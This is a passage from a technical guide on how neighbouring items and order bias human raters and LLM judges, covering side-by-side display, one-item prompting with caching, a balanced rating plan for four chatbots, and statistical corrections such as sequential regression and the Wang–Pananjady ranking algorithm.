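Showing annotators three translations at a time saved 31% of their time and gave the best agreement between them. But annotators were less consistent with themselves when they saw two at a time than when they saw one. Showing translations together also narrowed the score gap between a leading system and the weakest one, whereas contrast between translations on the same screen would widen it.

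The team then compared the scores the same translation received beside stronger and weaker translations. Stronger ones lowered its score by about 0.5 points out of 100, with estimates from 0.2 to 1.4 depending on the number of translations and the measure of strength. This is a contrast effect, though the published estimates have no margins of error. It is far smaller than the shifts in the Atari trials. The raters were professional translators who marked errors before scoring, and most of the systems were fairly close in quality. Any of these factors could explain the difference.

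A half-point shift could still matter at the top of the ranking, where the best two systems were only 0.6 points apart with three translations on the screen. Choosing each screen's translations at random places every system's output beside a similar mix of other translations on average. The shift should therefore largely cancel in the system averages, but it stays in the scores of single translations.

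Errors in a neighbouring text can also mislead raters. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023) showed 11 annotators four human translations of each passage in parallel. The best version occasionally scored below another. The researchers examined those cases and found that the annotators were mostly wrong, often because the source text or a faulty parallel version had misled them.

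Shuffling the columns did not fully hide where each version came from, because annotators sometimes recognised a translator by habits such as leaving foreign names unchanged. Annotators also estimated that they had gone back and changed about 20% of their finished passages. These changes correct some order effects, but they also mean that the final scores were not all given in a single pass.

#### When the alternatives change the choice

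When raters see answers side by side, their preference between two of them can depend on which others are shown. Suppose answer A is more accurate, answer B is easier to follow, and raters are evenly divided between them. The display is then expanded to include C, which is slightly less accurate than A and no easier to follow. A is more accurate than C and at least as easy to follow, while B is easier to follow than C but less accurate. Raters may now favour A over B, although neither has changed. Psychologists call this a decoy effect.

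The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds of a rater preferring A to B depend only on the scores of A and B, so it can't account for a decoy, a third answer that changes that preference. Showing only two answers at a time removes the decoy from the screen, but comparing four systems on one prompt then takes six choices instead of four scores, and comparing ten takes 45. If all the systems' answers fit on one screen, showing the complete set every time gives each system the same competitors. The ranking still applies only to that set, and adding another system could change it.

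LLM judges also seem to rank outputs better when they see them side by side. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) had three models evaluate translations separately and in pairs. With pairs, agreement with expert rankings rose from 68.0% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 67.0% to 68.3% for GPT-5.4, and stayed at 65.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Reversing the order within the pairs made no significant difference.

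But side-by-side display did not make the judges better at locating errors. They missed more of the real errors, although a larger share of the ones they marked were real. Separate evaluation is therefore better for a developer who wants a list of one system's faults, while side-by-side display is better for ranking a fixed set of systems.

### One item per prompt for LLM judges

Putting only one item in each prompt removes the influence of other items, because the judge never sees them. It does not remove the judge's own errors or its sensitivity to the wording of the instructions. Xie and Alanwar found that single-item verdicts are not a special standard for judging other verdicts. After they adjusted for overall strictness, single-item verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict across many batches about as often as the verdicts from one ordinary batch did.

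The usual objection is cost, since each prompt repeats the same instructions. A cache largely answers it. The provider stores the processed instructions and charges a reduced price when the next prompt begins with the same text. If the instructions take S tokens, each item takes L tokens and cached text costs a fraction f of the normal price, the input cost per item is

fS + L

Each item in a batch of k costs S/k + L without a cache, and fS/k + L with one. The table gives the costs for 2,000 tokens of instructions (S), 300 tokens per item (L), batches of 25 (k) and cached text at a tenth of the normal price (f).

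| Arrangement | Cost per item, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | 2,300 |
| One item per prompt, with cache | 500 |
| 25 items per prompt, no cache | 380 |
| 25 items per prompt, with cache | 308 |

With a cache, grading items separately costs 32% more than grading them in uncached batches and 62% more than in cached ones. It would be cheaper than uncached batches of fewer than ten items. These figures exclude the cost of generating the judge's answers and the one-time cost of storing the instructions.

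For caching to work, all the shared text has to come before the item, so a prompt that ends with "now grade the answers above" needs rewriting. Commercial providers also set a minimum length for cached text, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so short instructions may get no discount. Teams that run their own models have no such minimum. They can also keep many items in one prompt and block the model's attention between them, as long as each item's label and position number don't depend on where the item appears in the prompt.

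A team that has to batch items, for example because a service accepts only lists, can grade every item in several new random batches and average the scores. This reduces the influence of both the order and the neighbouring items, and works better than taking a majority vote. Xie and Alanwar calculate that if only order mattered, averaging nine scores would leave 34% to 37% of the changed decisions, fewer than a majority vote of nine would leave.

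Repeating the batches quickly cancels out the token savings. In the example above, three rounds of uncached batches use 1,140 tokens per item, more than twice as many as grading each item alone with a cache.

In a long conversation, a team can balance the history so that the judge has seen equal numbers of good and bad items, with matching verdicts. This should remove the difference in verdicts between mostly positive and mostly negative histories. It doesn't restore the verdicts the judge would give with no history, since Temkit's balanced histories also made "yes" more common. The team can at least expose every item to the same influence by starting each prompt with the same balanced set of graded examples, which can be cached.

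Before relying on batch grading, a team can grade a sample of outputs one at a time, grade it again in batches using two different random groupings, and count how many decisions differ. Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting this count alongside the effect of a trivial change, such as renaming the item labels. The check needs no human ratings.

### A plan for four models, 200 prompts and ten raters

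Suppose a team wants to rank four chatbots and also keep usable scores for their individual answers. If four people rate each of the 800 answers to its 200 prompts, the team can show each prompt's answers in all four orders of the balanced square. That makes 3,200 scores, or 320 for each of ten raters. At two minutes per score, each rater works for about 11 hours.

The team can build the batches as follows:

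1. For each prompt, assign the letters A to D to the four models at random. This hides the models' identities and prevents any model from always having the same place in an order.
2. Divide the prompts into 20 sets of ten. Number the prompts in each set, and the raters, from 0 to 9. Prompt 0 goes to raters 0, 1, 3 and 6, who use the first, second, third and fourth orders. Prompt 1 goes to raters 1, 2, 4 and 7, and so on, starting again at 0 after 9.
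3. Each rater now has four prompts from every set, one in each order, and 80 prompts in total. Every two raters share at least 20 prompts, which makes it possible to compare their strictness.
4. Shuffle the 80 prompts separately for each rater and divide them into eight sessions of ten. Keep the four answers to a prompt together, and show them one at a time.
5. Add one good and one poor anchor to each session, at random places between prompts. Rotate several anchors of each kind.
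6. Begin with the same five practice answers for everyone, from very poor to excellent, and discard their scores. Describe in words what each score means.

The log should record the rater, the session, the time, the prompt, the model, the order used, the score, and the item shown immediately before. If raters may go back and change a score, the log should keep both the first score and the final one.

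To check for a remaining sequence effect, the team first subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores. It then looks at the answers from the two middle-ranked models. Each answer has one score from a rater who had just read the best model's answer to the same prompt, and one from a rater who had just read the weakest model's. The team subtracts the score given after the best model's answer from the score given after the weakest model's, then averages the differences over all 400 answers.

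With no sequence effect, the average should be close to zero. A positive average means contrast and a negative one means assimilation. If a single score typically has a random error of one point, the 95% margin is about ±0.14 points. If the best and weakest models are 1.5 points apart and the contrast strength is 0.2, the expected difference is 0.3 points, so the check would probably detect it.

Periods when a rater scores generously are unlikely to distort this comparison. The team decides in advance which answers each rater reads and in what order, so generous scoring should be equally common on both sides.

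The anchors provide a second check in case the four models are too close in quality for their answers to produce much contrast on average. The team compares answers rated straight after a good anchor with those rated straight after a poor one, measuring each score against the other three raters' scores for the same answer. There are only 80 cases of each kind, so the margin of error is wider, about ±0.36 points. But the anchors can differ by four points or more, so any contrast between prompts has a good chance of showing up.

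If either check finds an effect, the models' average scores remain usable, because every model's answers appeared among nearly the same mix of other answers. The scores of individual answers need more caution, especially if the team plans to turn answers with close scores into preference pairs or adjust the scores after collection.

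## Statistical correction of ratings already collected

If the organisers recorded what each rater saw before each score, they can estimate how much the previous item shifts a score and subtract the shift. The simplest method is a regression that fits

score = item + rater + position + b × (previous item's quality − average quality) + error

The first three terms account for how good the item is, how generous the rater is, and any rise or fall in scores over the session. The coefficient b is the change in score for each extra point of quality in the previous item, so a negative b means contrast and a positive b means assimilation.

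Suppose average quality is 5 and two equally strict raters score the same answer. One has just read an answer of quality 7 and gives a 4.6. The other has just read an answer of quality 3 and gives a 5.4. A difference of four points in the previous answer goes with a difference of −0.8 in the score, so b = −0.8/4 = −0.2. The regression combines many comparisons like this one. Subtracting the sequence term gives

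- 4.6 − (−0.2)(7 − 5) = 5.0 for the first score
- 5.4 − (−0.2)(3 − 5) = 5.0 for the second

A different answer has only one score, a 4.8 from a rater who had just read the answer of quality 3, and correction lowers it to 4.4. Before correction, it looked better than the answer the first rater scored 4.6, but after correction it is the weaker of the two.

The previous item's quality has to be estimated from other raters' scores, as in the interview study by Radbruch and Schiprowski, and those scores contain errors. Suppose the organisers average three other raters' scores, each with a typical error of one point, and the answers themselves differ in quality by about one point. The errors then shrink the estimated b from −0.2 to about −0.15, and the correction only halves the typical shift.

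Even a perfect correction makes single scores only slightly more accurate. In this example the typical shift is 0.2 points and the rater's other errors are about one point, so removing the shift reduces the total error from 1.02 points to 1.00. Correction is more useful when the shifts don't average out, for example when one model's answers mostly followed strong ones.

For pairwise comparisons, the same idea adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model. If raters judge each answer against the one just before it, the log-odds of choosing the answer they read first are

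(q_first − q_second) + c(q_first − q_previous)

Here c is the strength of contrast and q_previous is the quality of the last item before the pair. An added constant can account for raters who favour whichever answer comes first. This version appears to be untested on real preference data.

### The rater's own last score

The rater's previous score is always available as a substitute for the previous item's quality, but a correction based on it mixes three influences. After a high score, contrast lowers the next score, while a period of lenient scoring or a pull towards the previous number raises it.

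Suppose answer quality has a standard deviation of 1, and each extra point of quality in one answer lowers the next score by 0.2 through contrast. The rater's leniency also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 80% of it carries over to the next item. Contrast then contributes −0.2 × 1² = −0.2 to the covariance between consecutive scores, and leniency contributes 0.8 × 0.5² = +0.2. These cancel, so the regression shows no sequence effect. If leniency varied slightly more, the coefficient would be positive, and the correction would further lower the scores after good answers, which contrast had already lowered.

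Organisers who also want to remove drift can add a separate term for how far the rater's last few scores were above other raters' scores for the same items. This term would capture both periods of generous scoring and any pull towards earlier scores, but it would not distinguish between them.

Many standard models adjust for raters but leave out neighbouring items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, models the log-odds of a summary getting the next higher rating as its quality minus the rater's severity, the criterion's difficulty, and a threshold for that rating. Any contrast effect in such a model ends up in the estimated quality or in the unexplained error.

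### Recovering the rater's impressions

*Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (Mozer, Pashler and colleagues, 2010) treats each rating as a distorted report of a hidden impression. It argues that people can't use a rating scale absolutely and instead rely on recent experience for reference points. Because the resulting distortion is regular, a model can partly reverse it.

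Their model is a conditional random field, which infers the whole sequence of impressions together instead of correcting one rating at a time. Psychological theories of relative judgement limit the patterns it can learn. The team fitted and tested it on a simple length-estimation task with known true answers, where it reduced the error in people's judgements by more than 20%.

Knowing the true values also makes it safe to use the rater's own earlier scores, because the model only has to learn which patterns of scores go with which true values. It doesn't matter whether contrast, a pull towards the last number or drift produced those patterns. In a chatbot study, anchor items could supply some known values, though probably far fewer than a length task does.

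Mozer, Link and Pashler, in *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure For Improving The Reliability Of Human Judgments*, removed the need for known answers. Their procedure uses the items' identities and the ratings to estimate both the raters' impressions and the influence of recent judgements. They tested it on ratings of the distance between dots, the appeal of films based on advertisements, and the morality of actions, and it recovered the impressions more accurately. The last two tasks are closer to rating chatbot answers, but all three use short, simple items.

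### Scores that depend on rank so far

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, correct a different problem, which is that a rater starts without knowing how good the other items will be. In their model, a score depends on the item's place in the sequence and its rank among the items seen so far. If the item in place t ranks r-th from the bottom, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

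r/(t + 1) + error

The first item always gets about 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets about 1/3 or 2/3, and later items can get more extreme scores. This is a sensible way to rate. Wang and Pananjady prove that if all orders are equally likely, r/(t + 1) is the estimate of an item's final relative rank with the smallest expected squared error.

This scoring rule can still put items in the wrong order. Suppose four items arrive with the worst first, then the third-worst, the best and the second-worst. Without rating error, they score 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.40, so the second-worst item scores below the worst. Wang and Pananjady show that, with four or more items, any rule that uses only an item's place in the sequence and its rank among the items seen so far will make such a mistake in at least one arrival order.

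#### The experiment with circles

To test the model, Wang and Pananjady had 240 online workers judge five circles of different sizes. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders. The circles appeared one at a time, and the workers estimated where each ranked in size among all five, using ten bands from the lowest 10% to the highest 10%. They knew there would be five circles, earned more for accurate answers and couldn't go back.

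The average scores started close together and spread out, as the calibration account predicts. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored somewhat higher. But the circles got different scores even when they were shown first, so the workers must have had some idea of the likely sizes, perhaps from the instructions or the size of their screens.

In a second experiment, 50 workers each judged ten circles. Half saw five small circles and then the five largest, while the other half saw the five largest twice. The last five circles averaged 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones. This is clearly a contrast effect, though it could come from all the earlier circles as easily as from the most recent one.

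A third experiment tested whether the scores put circles in the wrong order. Fifty workers saw the smallest circle first, then the three largest, then the second-smallest. Afterwards, 25 of them remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had not given it a higher score. Forgetting therefore can't fully explain the mistakes.

#### The correction step by step

The correction algorithm works through the scores in the order the rater gave them. For each score, it finds the rank whose predicted score is closest to the actual score and inserts the item at that rank in a growing list. The table shows this for answers A to D, using the earlier order with small errors added to the scores.

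| Answer | Score | Possible scores without error | Closest rank from the bottom | List, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | A |
| B | 0.70 | 0.33, 0.67 | 2 | A, B |
| C | 0.72 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 3 | A, B, C |
| D | 0.43 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 2 | A, D, B, C |

The raw scores put D last, but the algorithm correctly puts it above A. The algorithm produces only a ranking, so a team that needs corrected scores can't use it directly.

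If the model is right and the scores contain no errors, the algorithm always recovers the true ranking. If the scores have errors of at most δ and the items are in random order, the average distance between an item's estimated and true rank, as a share of the list's length, is at most a constant times δ. For small δ and long enough lists, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constants are unspecified, so the result shows how the ranking error shrinks as scores get more accurate, but not how large it will be.

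Ranking by raw scores doesn't have this guarantee. Under the model, the first of 100 items always scores near the middle, so its estimated rank would be wrong by about 25 places on average, however precise the scores were.

Raters often have some idea of what to expect, so Wang and Pananjady also describe a version that treats the rater as having already seen n₀ items. With n₀ = 5, the first item's score can run from 1/7 to 6/7 instead of always being near 1/2. A larger n₀ means less correction.

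The algorithm did less well on real scores. In the experiment with all 120 orders, it corrected too much, especially with small values of n₀, and the raw scores gave a better ranking than the corrected ones.

The algorithm beat raw scores in the second experiment with n₀ at 5 or 10, and in the third with various settings. But the researchers had chosen the orders in those two experiments to produce a bias, so the first experiment is a better guide to how the algorithm performs when the order is random.

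One proposed way to choose n₀ is to find the value at which two raters who saw the same sequence agree most. This could be misleading, because raters who see the same order share the errors that order causes. Agreement between raters who saw different orders would be a better test.

The algorithm also doesn't correct for contrast with the item immediately before. In the model, an excellent answer affects a later score equally whether the rater read it a moment ago or twenty answers ago. Only its rank matters, not how much better it was. The algorithm is most relevant to the first few answers in a session, and less so for experienced raters or those who have just done practice items. Wang and Pananjady recommend it as an aid to discussion, for example to flag cases where the corrected and raw rankings disagree.

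### Items that workers see together

*Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* (Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2015) presents a correction for yes-or-no labels when a worker sees several items at once. In its model, the worker sometimes judges each item independently and sometimes ranks the batch, decides how many items deserve a "yes", and gives a "yes" to that many from the top.

The ranking follows the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items. Each item's chance of coming first is its value divided by the total for the batch. Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being flagged as inappropriate when a worker judges it independently. In a batch with four harmless comments valued at 0.1 each, it would also get the only flag 60% of the time (0.6/1.0). If a blatantly inappropriate comment valued at 0.9 replaces one of the harmless ones, the contrast effect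 lowers that chance to 33% (0.6/1.8).

The correction first uses items with known labels to estimate how often workers judge independently and how many items they tend to flag when they don't. It then gives the remaining items the values that make the workers' labels most probable, and labels an item "yes" if its value is above 0.5.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the model on LinkedIn comments that workers had checked in batches of five. The data came from Zhuang and Young's *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, which had confirmed that items in a batch affect each other's labels. By the model's estimate, workers judged comments independently 79% of the time. When they compared comments instead, they flagged none more than 60% of the time and exactly one about 25% of the time, so they were likely to miss at least one inappropriate comment in a batch that contained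 two.

The table compares the results with experts' labels for 651 comments. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of inappropriate comments found.

| Method | Inappropriate comments found | F1 | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.7% | 86.1 | 29 |
| Majority vote with an adjusted threshold | 85.0% | 88.5 | 25 |
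| Batch correction | 87.6% | 90.4 | 21 |

About half of the improvement came from changing the share of votes needed to flag a comment, which requires no model of batches. The full correction fixed a net four more labels, and without a margin of error it is hard to know whether that gain would recur. However, the correction needed little training data, since its results stayed about the same with only 100 training batches.

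In simulated data, majority voting got worse as the number of batches per item grew, because more votes don't remove a shared tendency to flag too few items. Zhuang and colleagues also describe a version for ratings, in which each rank within a batch has its own typical score, but did not test it.

### Correcting LLM judges

A recent correction for LLM judges uses the judge's previous verdict. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, model yes-or-no verdicts on many items in one prompt as

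log-odds of "yes" = item + β × (previous verdict) + γ × (first in the batch) + batch

The previous verdict is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The last term allows for a judge being stricter in some batches than in others.

They fitted the model to verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. Up to about 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could arise because the set is small and a good proposal can't follow itself. The item term in the model removes that artefact, and β was still negative for all three judges. For Gemini it was −0.53, enough to lower a 50% chance of acceptance to about 37%.

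Verdicts further back also affected GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so Li and Ding added terms for the last three verdicts to their statistical models of these two LLMs. They then checked their statistical models on 100 new batches. Of 36 frequencies, such as how often a "yes" followed a "no", 34 fell within the predicted 95% ranges.

Correcting for order helped modestly in simulations of choosing the best of six items. With settings based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 batches, simple averages over random orders identified the best item 48.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for corrected estimates and 51.2% for simple averages over balanced orders. Correction and balanced ordering therefore seem about equally effective here. With settings based on Gemini, neither made a noticeable difference.

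The improvement was much larger when Li and Ding compared two groups of items, but most of it is unrelated to order. For example, if one group has items with log-odds of −2 and +1, and both items in the other group have −0.5, the groups have the same average log-odds but average acceptance rates of 43% and 38%. In simulations with such groups, a test on acceptance rates gave false positives 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150. A standard test based on the model had a false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

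The acceptance rate is misleading only if the goal is to compare average quality on the log-odds scale. A developer who wants to know what share of answers is acceptable should use the acceptance rate.

Li and Ding also had the judges compare two statistical methods for finding related terms in research papers. In an earlier study, people had preferred the results of one method. The corrected analysis favoured the same method for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and was inconclusive for Gemini. Simple averages favoured it only for GPT-5.4-mini, were inconclusive for Claude Haiku 4.5 and significantly favoured the other method for Gemini. But Li co-wrote the earlier study, which introduced the preferred method, so the human preference is a weak standard for judging either analysis.

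Like any correction based on the rater's own last score, the model can't distinguish a judge's reaction to the previous proposal's quality from its reaction to its own verdict on that proposal. All 30 proposals appeared in every batch, so the correction can't remove the influence of which items share the prompt. Xie and Alanwar found that voting over several orders doesn't remove this influence either. Li and Ding have so far developed the method only for yes-or-no verdicts.

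### When correction can add bias

A regression can't separate an item's quality from the influence of the item before it if that preceding item is always the same. An answer that always follows an excellent one might score low because of contrast or because it is poor. The organisers could have some of the items rated again in other orders, estimate b from those, and apply it to the rest, but only if someone recorded the original order.

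The direction of the effect also has to be estimated from the data. Suppose a team assumes contrast with b = −0.2, but its raters assimilate with b = +0.1. After an answer two points better than average, the next score is 0.2 points too high. The correction adds another 0.4, which triples the error to 0.6 points.

*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) found a similar risk in correcting for workers who label far more items than others. In simulations, giving those workers' labels less weight improved accuracy if the workers were less accurate than average, but made the results worse otherwise. Teams usually can't tell which case applies without knowing the true labels.

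Correction can increase the error even when the estimate of b has the right direction. It reduces the error only if the estimate is off by less than the size of b. With 100 scores, typical errors of one point, and previous items whose quality also varies by about one point, the standard error of b is at least 0.1, so a true effect of −0.05 would be too small to correct reliably. With 2,500 scores, the standard error could be as low as 0.02, and correction would probably help.

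A single b may also be wrong for many pairs of items. Suppose the true coefficient is −0.3 when consecutive answers are on the same topic and zero when they are on different topics, and both cases are equally common. The regression would estimate b at about −0.15. Correcting with that estimate would remove only half of the shift from same-topic pairs and would add a shift in the opposite direction to different-topic pairs. Separate coefficients for similar and dissimilar neighbours would fix this, but estimating them takes more data.

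A team can test a correction before using it by holding out the scores of some raters who saw the items in different orders. It fits the correction to the remaining scores, then checks whether the corrected scores predict the held-out scores better than the raw scores do. If they don't, the team should keep the raw scores.
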